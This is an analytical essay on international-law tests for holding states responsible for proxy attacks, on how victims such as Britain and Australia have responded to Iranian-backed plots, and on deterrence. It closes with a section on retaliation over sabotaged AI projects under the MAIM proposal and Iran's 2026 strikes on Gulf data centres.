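Most disputes concern groups that a state supports heavily without ordering each attack. The leading case is Nicaragua's claim against the United States, which the ICJ decided in 1986. The United States was backing the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. It did not take part in the merits stage of the case.

In *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and Against Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for the mining of Nicaraguan ports but not for the contras' abuses of civilians. An American agency had paid, instructed and supervised the people who laid the mines. The United States had also largely financed, trained, armed and organised one of the contra forces, selected the contras' leaders and helped to plan some of their operations. But to hold it responsible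 for the abuses, Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had effective control of the operations in which they took place. The judges reasoned that a dependent force could commit such abuses without its sponsor's control.

The court still ruled against the United States, holding by twelve votes to three that arming, training and financing the contras broke the rule against intervening in another state's affairs, and that part of this support also broke the ban on using force. A state is therefore responsible for arming a group even when it isn't legally responsible for how the group uses the weapons.

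In 1999 the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a looser test. It was hearing the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb convicted of war crimes, and had to decide whether the war in Bosnia was still international after Yugoslavia officially withdrew its army in May 1992. According to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Duško Tadić*, the judges found that the effective control test did not match the practice of courts and states. They held that a state need only have overall control of an organised armed group. Money, weapons and training alone don't establish this. The state must have a role in organising, coordinating or planning the group's military actions, but it doesn't have to choose the targets.

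The judges' reasoning appears in *Internal armed forces acting on behalf of a foreign power*, a digest by the tribunal's successor, the IRMCT. A militia has a chain of command and its members obey it, so a state that controls the top controls the rest. The same isn't true of a lone recruit or a group without military organisation, so for them the tribunal required specific instructions from the state for the act, or the state's public approval afterwards. Overall control is therefore no easier to prove than effective control when the proxy is a few teenagers committing arson.

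The ICJ rejected the looser "overall control" test for state responsibility in 2007, when it ruled on Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. It said the test stretched the link between a state's conduct and its responsibility "almost to breaking point". Bosnia had argued that genocide consists of many separate acts, so judges should look at control over the whole campaign. The court replied that the rules of attribution don't change with the crime unless states have agreed on a special rule. It required instructions or effective control for each operation, and found neither in the 1995 Srebrenica massacre.

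The ICJ's ruling carries more weight here because the court judges states, while the tribunal judged only individuals. But the court's main argument, that a state is responsible only for its own conduct, does not settle the question in dispute, which was when a militia's conduct becomes the state's own.

The court still found Serbia responsible for breaking its separate duty to prevent the genocide (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, 2007, *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention*).

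### Due diligence

States also have a general duty not to let others use their territory to harm foreign states. The classic case began in October 1946, when two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel and more than 40 sailors died. The ICJ could not establish who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge and Albania had not warned the ships.

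This duty, called due diligence, depends on knowledge. The court did not presume that Albania knew about everything on its territory, but it let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, since a government can hardly collect direct proof inside another country. The court also ruled that the Royal Navy had violated Albania's sovereignty three weeks after the explosions, when it swept the channel without permission, partly to gather evidence.

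How far the duty applies to hacking is disputed. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which legal experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, applies it to cyberspace. In the experts' view, a state that knows its territory is being used for an operation with serious consequences for another state must take feasible steps to stop it. They did not think a state must monitor its networks to prevent attacks.

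The manual is not legally binding. France, Germany and the Netherlands treat due diligence in cyberspace as a legal obligation, while Britain and Israel have doubted that states have accepted a binding rule. In 2015, a UN group of government experts included a similar commitment in its list of voluntary norms. Countries with large hosting industries have reason to be cautious, because foreign hackers routinely rent or hijack their servers.

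If the duty is binding, a victim state can respond to a breach with countermeasures, which are steps that would otherwise be unlawful, such as suspending a treaty obligation. Countermeasures can't involve force.

### When a victim may answer with force

The UN Charter bans force between states but preserves the right of self-defence after an armed attack, a term it doesn't define. Customary law adds that the response must be necessary and proportionate, as the International Court of Justice noted in the Nicaragua case. In that case, the court counted only the gravest uses of force as armed attacks and suggested that a border skirmish might not qualify. A series of small attacks might together amount to an armed attack, but the court has never settled how.

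A state can commit an armed attack through a proxy. Under the wording the UN General Assembly adopted in 1974, it does so by sending armed bands whose violence is grave enough, or by its "substantial involvement" in this. The ICJ held that supplying weapons or logistical support is not enough. Judge Robert Jennings, in dissent, thought that supplying weapons could be enough when combined with other involvement, and that the majority had left victims of such support without a lawful way to fight back.

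As Jennings pointed out, a sponsor that arms a militia can break the ban on force without giving its victim the right to use force in return. Much deniable retaliation falls into this gap.

A claim of self-defence can also fail for lack of evidence. In 1987 and 1988 the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms after a missile hit a tanker and a mine damaged an American frigate. In 2003 the ICJ found that the United States had not proved Iran responsible, although it regarded the evidence about the mine as highly suggestive. Evidence that persuades a government to strike, by the reasoning set out earlier, can therefore fall short of what a court requires.

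Some governments also claim a right to use force against an armed group in a country whose government is unwilling or unable to stop it. The United States relied on this in 2014 when it bombed the Islamic State group in Syria without the Syrian government's consent. Mexico and Brazil have objected that the UN Charter contains no such exception, and critics add that the attacking state would itself decide whether the other state had done enough. The ICJ has not endorsed the doctrine. In 2005 it rejected Uganda's claim of self-defence against Congo because the rebels who had attacked Uganda were not acting for Congo, and it left open whether a state may respond to large-scale attacks by irregular forces.

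Even to its supporters, the doctrine would be of little use against hired criminals, because it concerns the country where the attackers are, and a country such as Sweden or Britain can arrest them.

Deniable retaliation is hard to justify under these rules. Self-defence exists to stop an attack, not to punish one. A state that relies on it must also report to the UN Security Council, and in the Nicaragua case the court counted the United States' failure to do so against its claim of self-defence. Before taking countermeasures, a state must normally call on the other side to stop. Iran had a strong legal complaint about Stuxnet and the killing of its scientists, but a state can't use such a complaint to defend retaliation it denies carrying out.

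### Four kinds of proxy

The table shows how responsibility falls away as the sponsor steps back.

| What the sponsor does | Effective control | Overall control | Other rules it may break | Force in self-defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders the attack | State's act | State's act | – | If the attack is grave enough |
| Helps plan a militia's campaign | State's act only for operations it controls | State's act | Non-intervention, ban on force | Disputed |
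| Arms and trains a group | Not the state's act | Not the state's act | Non-intervention, ban on force | No, according to the ICJ |
| Only pays a group | Not the state's act | Not the state's act | Non-intervention | No |
| Tolerates a group on its territory | Not the state's act | Not the state's act | Due diligence | Only under the "unwilling or unable" claim |

The simplest case is a gang that an intelligence officer directs by video call. If he instructs it to burn a particular building, both tests make the arson his government's act, though a single fire would hardly count as an armed attack. The case is harder if the caller belongs to a militia, as American prosecutors allege of the attacks claimed by HAYI. Under overall control, Iran would be responsible for orders from Kata'ib Hizballah if it helped plan the militia's military activity in general. Effective control would require proof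 that Iran instructed or controlled the operations in Europe. Neither test would be needed if Mohammad Baqer Saad Dawood al-Saadi was acting as an IRGC officer rather than as a militia member with friends in the IRGC.

A ransomware crew is not acting for the state under either test if its government merely leaves it alone. President Biden's complaint to Moscow after the Colonial Pipeline attack was close to a due diligence claim. Russia could have said it didn't know of DarkSide's plans, but that defense gets weaker each time another government names a gang and asks for arrests. If the FSB asked Conti to steal Bellingcat's files, the theft would be Russia's act, but the gang's ordinary extortion would not be.

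A state's responsibility for hacking by a company that sells stolen data can vary from one break-in to the next. Even a state-owned company counts as separate from the state unless it exercises public powers or the state uses its ownership to get a particular result. When a Chinese police bureau names a target and i-Soon breaks in, China is responsible because the bureau gave the instruction, and China answers for city and provincial bureaus as well as ministries. But a bureau has not ordered a theft if it only buys the data later from a hacker who stole it in the hope of finding a buyer.

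A state that secretly buys stolen data may not have adopted the theft as its own. In 2002 the Yugoslav tribunal held that NATO-led peacekeepers had not adopted a kidnapping when unknown men seized a suspect and handed him over to them. The peacekeepers were a "mere beneficiary". A state that pays for data does more than benefit, particularly if it publishes a list of what it wants, but a secret purchase is still far from an open acknowledgement of the theft. Attributing the theft to the state may also achieve little, because no general rule of international law clearly bans peacetime espionage.

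The attack on Tower 22 is the obvious example of a militia using a sponsor's drones. It would not meet the effective control test if it really did surprise Tehran. Under the overall control test, the drone proves little by itself. Qaani's visit to Baghdad is better evidence, because Kata'ib Hizballah stopped its attacks within a day of it. The ability to stop a campaign doesn't prove that Iran planned it, but it suggests that Iran was more than a supplier.

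Iraq may be easier to hold responsible than the government accused of supplying the drone, even though Iraq's government wanted the attacks to stop. Many of these militias formally belong to Iraq's armed forces, and a state is responsible for what its forces do even when they disobey orders. Iraq could reply that the men were not acting as Iraqi soldiers.

Different rules apply when the proxy is another state. Under Articles 16 and 17, a state that knowingly helps another to break the law is responsible for its help, while one that directs and controls the other state is responsible for the unlawful act itself. Russia would be responsible for giving Iran targeting data if it knew that Iran would use the data for unlawful strikes. Those articles don't cover help to a group that isn't a state.

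### Proposals to lower the bar

Awn Al-Khasawneh, the ICJ's vice-president, dissented in the Bosnian case, arguing that overall control is a more appropriate test than effective control for crimes that a state and a group commit with a common purpose (International Court of Justice, 2007). The argument has some force for proxies in general. If both sides already want the same attack, the sponsor has no need to order it, so a test based on orders will miss the closest partnerships.

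In 2013, Peter Margulies, an American law professor, proposed a different change for cyberattacks. Under his "virtual control" test, a state that finances and equips hackers would have to show that it was not responsible for what they did. This would help because the sponsor holds most of the evidence. But a state can't easily prove that it gave no order, and an impostor who copied the hackers' tools could leave an innocent government with the burden of proof.

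A lower bar would also make governments that favour it responsible for their own proxies' attacks. If NBC's report about the MEK was right, Israel financed, trained and armed the people who killed Iran's scientists. If that support were enough under the law, Israel would be responsible for each killing. The United States would likewise have been responsible for whatever the Afghan guerrillas did with its weapons. In commentary reproduced by IHRDA, an African human-rights institute, the International Law Commission gave a more basic reason for caution, which is that people often act on their own account and the law should recognise that.

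The most serious objection to accepting a looser link between sponsor and proxy is that, if it also justified self-defence, every militia attack could become grounds for bombing the militia's supplier. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States went to war with the Taliban for sheltering al-Qaeda, without showing that the Taliban had ordered the attacks, and many governments supported it. Some lawyers think that response lowered the standard for using force against any sponsor, while others see it as an exception for an attack that killed almost 3,000 people.

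Governments could accept overall control as the test for compensation and countermeasures while keeping the stricter rule for the use of force. This would address the concern that a looser test could lead to war, and it would give states another reason not to arm militias. It would not help against a sponsor that hires strangers, because even the looser test requires specific instructions or public approval in that case.

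## What victims have done to the sponsors

As long as it avoids force, a government can punish a sponsor without meeting a court's test for whether the sponsor controlled the attackers. It can expel a diplomat without giving a reason and freeze an officer's assets based on secret intelligence. Governments have used such measures against Iran many times. It is hard to tell whether they worked, because outsiders rarely hear about the plots that a sponsor abandons.

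### Naming and prosecuting

Prosecution is one of the oldest responses and may also be the most successful. In September 1992 gunmen killed four Iranian Kurds, including a dissident leader, in a Berlin restaurant. In April 1997 a Berlin court convicted an Iranian and three Lebanese men and found that Iran's leaders had ordered the killings. Germany also sought the arrest of Ali Fallahian, Iran's intelligence minister at the time of the murders. EU governments recalled their ambassadors from Tehran for about seven months.

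USIP's list of Iranian plots has no killing of a dissident in western Europe between 1992 and December 2015, when an assassin shot Mohammad Reza Kolahi Samadi in the Netherlands. But the list omits Reza Mazlouman, a former deputy minister whom an assassin killed near Paris in 1996, so the pause probably began at about the time of the 1997 verdict. Iranians also elected a new president, Mohammad Khatami, in May 1997, and he wanted better relations with Europe, so the court and the ambassadors don't fully explain the pause.

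American prosecutors have since charged Iranian officers who are out of their reach. In August 2022 they accused Shahram Poursafi, an IRGC member, of trying to hire someone to murder John Bolton, a former national security adviser. The man he tried to hire was working for the FBI. Bolton took the case as proof that "Iran does not fear U.S. deterrence". In 2024 prosecutors charged an IRGC general, Ruhollah Bazghandi, over a plot to kill the activist Masih Alinejad in New York. Two years later Britain described him as the head of the IRGC's counter-espionage operations, so the indictment doesn't seem to have ended his career.

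Prosecutors have had more success with the people such officers hire. In July 2026 a British court jailed two Romanians for stabbing a journalist from a Persian-language television station in March 2024, and the judge said they had done it on behalf of Iran's government, the Daily Herald reported.

Even an agent serving a long sentence may be freed early if the sponsor can take hostages. In 2023, Belgium released Assadollah Assadi, the diplomat behind the 2018 Paris bomb plot, in exchange for a Belgian aid worker whom Iran had imprisoned. In 1990, France freed the leader of a squad that had tried to kill Shapour Bakhtiar, a former Iranian prime minister. The man claimed that his release was part of a deal for three French hostages. Another team killed Bakhtiar near Paris the following year.

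### Sanctions

On 11 October 2011 the US Treasury sanctioned four Quds Force officers and Mansour Arbabsiar over the plot against the Saudi ambassador in Washington. The attacks on Israeli diplomats in Delhi and Tbilisi came four months later. Preparations for them went back to April 2011, so one can conclude only that the sanctions didn't stop a plan already under way.

The trafficker Naji Sharifi Zindashti is a better test of sanctions. The United States and Britain sanctioned him in January 2024 and the EU followed in 2025, yet he reportedly helped to recruit for the plot that Greece and North Macedonia uncovered in 2026. In October 2026 Britain sanctioned Bazghandi and a man it called a key organiser of Zindashti's network, according to The National's *‘Iran smells weakness’* (2026). Sanctions hurt the ransomware gang Evil Corp because its victims were companies that had to obey Western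 law. Zindashti lives in Iran and depends on Iranian protection, so a frozen account in London probably does him little harm.

Sanctions clearly haven't made Iranian-backed plots in Britain rare. The Foreign Office counted at least 15 credible Iranian-backed threats to kill or kidnap people there in 2022 and 2023 together, and more than 20 in 2025 alone. The two numbers may not measure the same thing, because the Daily Herald's account of the 2025 figure includes other serious crimes, and better detection would also raise the count.

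### Expelling diplomats

In August 2025 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that Australia's domestic intelligence service, ASIO, had linked Iran to two arson attacks, one on a kosher restaurant in Sydney in October 2024 and one on a synagogue in Melbourne that December. Iran denied the accusation. Australia expelled Iran's ambassador and three other officials, the first time it had expelled an ambassador since the Second World War, and moved its own diplomats out of Tehran. In November it listed the IRGC as a state sponsor of terrorism under a new law.

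ASIO's director general, Mike Burgess, said that the IRGC had reached the arsonists through a chain of intermediaries and that Iran's diplomats in Australia had not been involved. By that account, the expulsions punished Iran politically but removed no one who had run the attacks. It is unclear whether the expulsions had any effect on plotting. In June 2026, Australia and other governments condemned Iranian "malign actions" in Europe, North America and Australia, but they didn't say whether any of the Australian cases were new.

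Expelling diplomats does more damage when they are spies. European governments expelled about 600 Russian officials in 2022, and MI5 judged that more than 400 of them were spies. Russia then relied more on strangers it recruited online, who were less skilled but more numerous and could not be expelled as diplomats.

### Terrorist lists

The EU put Hezbollah's military wing on its terrorist list in July 2013, a year after the Burgas bombing. By then Bulgaria had said that two of the suspects belonged to that wing, and Cyprus had convicted Hossam Yaacoub. Hezbollah's intervention in Syria's civil war also helped persuade reluctant governments. The EU left Hezbollah's political party off the list, although the group's leaders say it is a single organisation.

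No known Hezbollah attack has killed anyone in the EU since Burgas. But in 2015 police in Cyprus found more than eight tonnes of ammonium nitrate, which can be used in explosives, in a house where a Hezbollah operative was staying. The group evidently still had the means to attack, and it was busy with the war in Syria in those years. The listing's most practical benefit was to the police. The Cipher Brief's *EU Takes Aim at Tehran*, an opinion article, calls the listing a good model because it let Europol, the EU's police agency, support Hezbollah investigations across the continent.

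The IRGC was a harder case because it is part of a state. Under EU rules, a national authority first had to link it to terrorism. A German court case in late 2023 did so, according to the Greek news site Liberal. France, Italy and Spain still hesitated, partly because Iran was holding some of their citizens.

European governments changed their minds about listing the IRGC in January 2026 because of repression inside Iran, where even the government admitted to 3,117 deaths in the crackdown on protests. The EU formally listed the IRGC on 19 February, froze its assets and banned anyone in the EU from funding it (Iran Watch's *EU Terrorist List* (2026)). Chatham House's *The EU’s IRGC terrorist designation marks a major shift on Iran* (2026) argues that European governments wanted to signal disapproval and deter others, and never expected the listing to change the IRGC's behaviour. The listing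 lost them most of their remaining influence in Tehran.

The listing was never fairly tested as a deterrent, because the war began nine days later. HAYI claimed its first attack in Europe on 9 March. On 13 July Britain designated the IRGC under a new State Threats Act, which made supporting the organisation punishable by up to 14 years in prison. Police stopped the vans near RAF Fairford 11 weeks later.

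On 1 November Iran responded with designations of its own, declaring the Royal Navy and the Royal Air Force terrorist organisations and classifying MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, as a "hostile group" (Rediff's *Iran designates UK's Navy, Air Force as 'terrorist organisations'* (2026)). The military designations hardly affect British pilots. The MI6 label matters more because it brings anyone Iran accuses of working with the agency under a law that increases the penalties for espionage.

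### The statement after Fairford

Governments have also jointly accused Iran, in growing numbers. Fourteen told Iran to stop in July 2025 (British Foreign Office, FCDO 2025), and 22 did so on 10 June 2026 in the FCDO's *Joint statement on Iranian State Threats and HAYI-claimed attacks* (2026). The 22 governments named the IRGC's intelligence organisation, the Quds Force and the MOIS. The Fairford plot and the attack on French refrigerators followed within four months, and the victims' governments later blamed Iran for both.

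On 12 October, 29 governments signed a statement condemning Iran over its alleged role in the Fairford incident, and Michalopoulos puts the eventual number at 35. The signatories included nearly all EU members, though Italy, Poland, Cyprus and Malta were missing from the first list. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, welcomed the statement, while Iran's ambassador in London denied the charge and offered to cooperate with the investigation (Shafaq News' *29 countries condemn Iran over alleged role in UK air base incident*).

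The wording shows how much the signatories compromised to reach agreement. IANS's *US, allies condemn Iran over Fairford plot* quotes them as saying that they "recognize the United Kingdom's attribution", which a government can do without having checked the evidence. They promised to find and prosecute anyone who carries out attacks for Iran, but threatened no particular penalty against Iran itself. Signing the statement still makes it harder for a government to plead uncertainty after the next attack. Within weeks, hackers were attacking shops across Europe, though nobody has proved that Iran was responsible.

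### Libya, 1986

On 5 April 1986 a bomb in a West Berlin discotheque killed two American soldiers and a Turkish woman and injured about 230 people. President Ronald Reagan blamed Libya, citing intercepted messages in which, he said, Tripoli had ordered its mission in East Berlin to attack Americans and the mission had later reported success. In 2001 a German court largely supported this account. It convicted four people and found that Libyan agents had planned the bombing, but could not establish that Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's leader, had ordered it.

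On 15 April 1986 American aircraft, some flying from British bases, bombed barracks, airfields and a training camp in Tripoli and Benghazi. Libya fired two missiles at the Italian island of Lampedusa and missed. Within days, kidnappers in Lebanon killed one American and two British hostages. Libya also kept arming the Irish Republican Army, which was fighting Britain. In November 1987 French customs seized a ship carrying about 150 tonnes of Libyan weapons to the group. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland and killed 270 people. A Scottish court later convicted a Libyan intelligence officer of the bombing.

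The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found in a 1993 study that attacks on American and British targets rose for a while after the 1986 American raid on Libya. Libya's behaviour changed more under UN sanctions, which began in 1992 with a demand that it hand over the Lockerbie suspects. Libya handed them over in 1999, and in 2003 it accepted responsibility for its officials' actions. The handover took seven years, but Libya knew what it had to do to end the sanctions, whereas the United States had not made its demands as clear when it bombed the country.

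### Soleimani, 2020

In December 2019 rockets killed an American contractor in Iraq. The United States blamed Kata'ib Hizballah and bombed its bases. A crowd then attacked the American embassy in Baghdad. On 3 January 2020 an American drone killed the Quds Force commander, Qassem Soleimani, and Abu Mahdi al-Muhandis, the founder of Kata'ib Hizballah. The Pentagon said Soleimani had been planning attacks on Americans. President Trump said four embassies had been at risk, but his defence secretary, Mark Esper, said he had seen no specific evidence of that.

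Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq five days later. Nobody died, but more than 100 American soldiers suffered brain injuries. In March rockets killed two Americans and a British soldier at Camp Taji, north of Baghdad, and a previously unknown group, Usbat al-Thairin, claimed the attack. American officials suspected that established militias were using the new name. Iraqi militias announced a conditional truce that October, but rockets killed another contractor in Erbil four months later.

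Trump also threatened a response "1,000 times greater in magnitude" in September 2020, after Politico reported that Iran was plotting to kill the American ambassador to South Africa. Iran denied the report, and South Africa said the American information did not suggest a credible threat. Nobody attacked the ambassador, which could mean that the warning worked or that there was never a plot. If the charges against Poursafi are true, the warning did not deter every plot.

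### The Houthis, 2025

On 15 March 2025 the United States began bombing the Houthis to stop their attacks on ships. Two days later Trump wrote that every Houthi shot would count as "a shot fired from the weapons and leadership of IRAN" and that Iran would suffer the consequences. The declaration was meant to hold Iran responsible for every attack, with or without evidence of its role in that attack. Iran replied that the Houthis made their own decisions.

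The Houthis kept firing, and on 4 May one of their missiles landed beside Israel's main airport. American aircraft hit more than 1,000 targets in Yemen but none in Iran, and on 12 April the United States opened nuclear talks with Iran. More fighting could have ruined those talks, so Iran had a reason to encourage the truce that the Houthis and the United States reached on 6 May. If Iran did encourage it, the threat against Iran may have achieved something without being carried out.

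The truce protected American ships but not others. In July 2025 the Houthis sank two cargo ships and killed several sailors, and in March 2026 they joined the war on Iran's side. When the United States did bomb Iran in June 2025, it cited Iran's nuclear programme as the reason.

### Iranian officers in Syria

Israel has spent years killing Iranian officers in Syria who armed and advised Hezbollah and other militias. Naftali Bennett, prime minister in 2021 and 2022, described the policy as going for the octopus's head instead of its tentacles. Israel seldom acknowledged these strikes, so it rarely published evidence against the men it killed. On 1 April 2024 its aircraft destroyed a building in Iran's embassy compound in Damascus, killing Mohammad Reza Zahedi, a senior Quds Force commander, and several other officers. An Israeli military spokesman said only that the building was a Quds Force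 base disguised as a civilian building.

Two months before the Damascus strike, Reuters reported that earlier strikes were leading the IRGC to withdraw senior officers from Syria and rely more on allied militias. Those strikes seem to have made Iran's presence more deniable. But Iran answered the Damascus strike openly, with its mass drone and missile attack on Israel. It attacked again that October with about 180 missiles, after Israel killed Hezbollah's leader Hassan Nasrallah and an IRGC general in Beirut. Hezbollah kept firing at northern Israel until a truce in November, by which time Israel had killed much of its leadership. Iran lost its positions in Syria less than two weeks after the truce began, mostly because rebels overthrew the government, its ally.

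### Whether holding sponsors responsible deters

The argument for blaming the sponsor regardless of the evidence is that doing so removes its reason to hide behind a proxy. If the victim announces that it will respond whether or not it knows who gave the order, using a proxy no longer protects the sponsor, and the sponsor has a reason to restrain even groups it never ordered to attack.

The best evidence for this is how Iran behaved after the militia attack on Tower 22. It had reason to fear an American strike and quickly told the Iraqi militias to stop.

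The example below uses invented numbers to show what such a policy depends on. Suppose a deniable attack is worth 1 to the sponsor, so the sponsor goes ahead if its expected loss is less than 1.

| What the victim does | Chance of punishment | Extra loss if punished | Expected loss | Does the sponsor attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishes only when sure who ordered the attack | 15% | 5 | 0.75 | Yes |
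| Blames the sponsor for every attack and always punishes it | 100% | 5 | 5 | No |
| Blames the sponsor for every attack but rarely punishes it | 10% | 5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Always punishes, but is already bombing the sponsor | 100% | 0.8 | 0.8 | Yes |

A sweeping threat that the victim rarely carries out can deter less than careful attribution, as the third row shows. Trump's declaration about the Houthis was probably such a threat, because Iran saw hundreds of strikes on Yemen and none on its own territory. If a victim always followed through, a militia that wanted a war between its sponsor and the victim could start one with a single rocket. The victim therefore has good reason to hold back, and a sponsor that understands this can doubt the threat.

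The fourth row is roughly Iran's position since February 2026. ECFR points out that Iran is at war with two nuclear-armed powers that openly seek to overthrow its government, and that its relations with Europe are so poor that it may see little further risk in punishing Europeans. Consistent with this, attacks in Europe multiplied when the bombing began and declined after the April ceasefire, when Iran again had something to lose. The threat of punishment may deter Iran mainly when it isn't already being punished.

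Another objection is that sponsors respond to pressure by changing intermediaries. Iran turned to criminals after the arrest of Assadi, Russia turned to recruits it found online after the expulsions, and the Iraqi militias adopted new names after Soleimani's death. This is a serious objection to expecting pressure to end the attacks. But the replacements are often less capable, and a gang that lets police get hold of its phones is less dangerous than a Quds Force team. Pressure may therefore reduce the harm from each attack even if it doesn't reduce the number of attacks.

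### Advice to European governments

In November 2026, ECFR advised European governments, including Britain, Norway and Switzerland, to accuse Iran jointly and publicly after major attacks and to sanction the units responsible. It said they should at the same time use their existing intelligence contacts with the IRGC to warn privately which attacks would bring which consequences. The IRGC's terrorist listing doesn't forbid such contact.

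Governments would privately warn Iran of both penalties and lost benefits. They could threaten to recall ambassadors or close embassies, as some did in 2011. They could also warn that further attacks would slow efforts to revive diplomacy by the E4+R4, a new group of European and regional states, and might lead European voters to favour action against Iran. ECFR hopes publicity would start an argument inside Iran about whether the attacks are worth it, especially if Europeans keep their distance from the American and Israeli war.

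The plan assumes Tehran is still undecided about how far to go in Europe. ECFR infers this from Iran's refusal to claim the attacks, but a sponsor that had decided to continue would deny them too. The drop in attacks after April is better evidence that Iran's decisions can change.

Others want harsher measures. The Washington Institute's *A Ceasefire Won’t End Iran’s Terror War on Europe* (2026) argues that Iran will keep using proxies to carry out attacks, buy weapons and set up sham charities even if it returns to talks with Washington, so governments "must crack down harder". An article in The Cipher Brief calls on governments to use the IRGC listing to pursue the group's money and suppliers. The Media Line's *Representatives of a Terrorist Organization Should Be Expelled From Europe* questions whether Iranian ambassadors should keep their usual immunities. In the British parliament, former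 deputy prime minister Oliver Dowden said that Iran "smells weakness" and called for direct action if it successfully attacked a British air base. Prime Minister Andy Burnham replied that Britain was already giving the "most robust response".

The Washington Institute is right that a ceasefire doesn't end the plots, since they continued at about their pre-war rate. More arrests and seizures would also fit with ECFR's approach, because neither requires cutting off contact. Dowden's proposal is much riskier, because a British strike would bring Britain openly into the war, and Iran's army has already said that another American attack would spread the fighting beyond the region.

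Expelling every ambassador would be easier, but ECFR's plan depends on keeping the threat of closing embassies in reserve, and a government can carry out that threat only once, as Australia already has.

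## Proxy channels for retaliation over sabotaged AI projects

Governments may one day have to decide how to respond to sabotage of artificial intelligence (AI) projects as well as nuclear plants. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI data company Scale AI, argue that a state close to building superintelligence would frighten its rivals enough to make them sabotage the project before it succeeded (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). By superintelligence they mean AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. In the resulting standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, each state would hold back from a bid for dominance because it expected the others to sabotage it.

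The sabotage could escalate in stages. Spies would find out what a rival was building. Hackers or insiders could then quietly disrupt a model's training so that it performed worse than expected. If that failed, a state could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply and, in the extreme, bomb the building, though Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary. The quiet methods resemble Stuxnet, whose damage was also mistaken at first for ordinary breakdowns.

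### Retaliation in the debate over MAIM

Hendrycks and colleagues describe in some detail what a saboteur might do, but they don't discuss proxies or how the victim would identify its attacker. Their critics have mostly focused on other questions. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence rests on a clear red line and MAIM does not. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* questions whether rivals could see how far a project had progressed. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review from the Washington think tank IAPS, divides the argument into three claims, the first about what China would expect to happen to it.

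Third parties also get little attention. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development, examined the proposal as a contest between the United States and China. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* notes that a third party might do the deterring in some scenarios but does not analyze them.

The debate comes closest to addressing retaliation when it discusses escalation. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also from MIRI, rate the risk of war as high in a world where states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. They list whether sabotage would provoke further escalation as an open research question and say that thinking about the scenario is at an early stage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, count escalation among the main drawbacks of deterring rivals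 this way. In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to the critics that the attempt to build superintelligence creates these tensions whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. That may be right, but it doesn't settle how a state would respond to sabotage of its project.

A state whose AI project was sabotaged would probably consider deniable retaliation, because it could hit back without giving its rival a public reason to strike the project again. But it would be less sure whom to punish than Iran was in 2012, after bombs had killed its scientists in the street, because training runs also fail for ordinary reasons. If the victim blamed the right state 70 per cent of the time, and the state it hit identified its attacker 60 per cent of the time, the saboteur would be hit and know who did it in 42 per cent of cases. In another 18 per cent, an innocent state would correctly identify its attacker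 but see the attack as unprovoked, and might retaliate.

Proxy retaliation may also take too long. MIRI quotes Hendrycks's example of a red line, thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research, and his view that such an effort would take months and be open to disruption. Preparations for the Delhi and Tbilisi bombings of February 2012 took about ten months. A reprisal that took as long to prepare might come after the AI race was over. A sponsor that wanted to retaliate sooner would need hackers already inside a network, recruits it could hire within weeks, or an ally already at war with the target.

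Retaliation through a proxy would also need a target the proxy could reach. Barnett and Scher think a regime of mutual sabotage requires security tight enough to keep advanced AI from non-state groups but loose enough for states to see and disrupt each other's projects. If laboratories have that level of security, a criminal gang probably couldn't get into one. The gang would have to attack something less protected that the laboratory depends on, or something unrelated, as the hackers who attacked French refrigerators did.

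In *AI Sovereignty*, a model of how states compete over AI, Clancy and Naugle (2026) list specialised chips, electricity, water and skilled staff among the things AI projects depend on. They add that a rival could use information operations to stir up communities that already resent new data centres and the power and water projects that serve them. This would take few resources, and the people encouraged need never know a rival was involved. Unfortunately, officials could also dismiss any local objection to a data centre as foreign work.

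### Iran's strikes on the Gulf's data centres

Iran has attacked computing infrastructure, though not through a proxy and not because anyone had sabotaged an Iranian AI project. Before dawn on 1 March 2026, the day after the war began, its drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). A third data centre, in Bahrain, was damaged by debris according to Clancy and Naugle, but by a nearby strike according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Banking apps and corporate services across the region went down. News Ghana describes the UAE strikes as the first time a country had deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime.

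A month later the IRGC named 18 companies as "legitimate targets", including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, Palantir, Boeing, JPMorgan Chase and the Emirati AI company G42, according to News Ghana. The IRGC accused American technology companies of helping to design and track targets for assassination, set a deadline of 8 p.m. Tehran time on 1 April, and told employees to leave their workplaces. Amazon wasn't on the list, but Iran struck its Bahrain site again on 1 April, a person familiar with the matter told the Financial Times. Iranian state media said an Oracle data centre in Dubai was struck on 2 April.

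Clancy and Naugle write that Iran's threats came to nothing. That seems true of the most dramatic threat, against Stargate UAE, a planned AI campus whose first phase will cost about $30 billion, but it doesn't fit the reports from Bahrain. Iran's list of threatened targets was still a poor guide to what it would hit, since the one confirmed victim wasn't on it.

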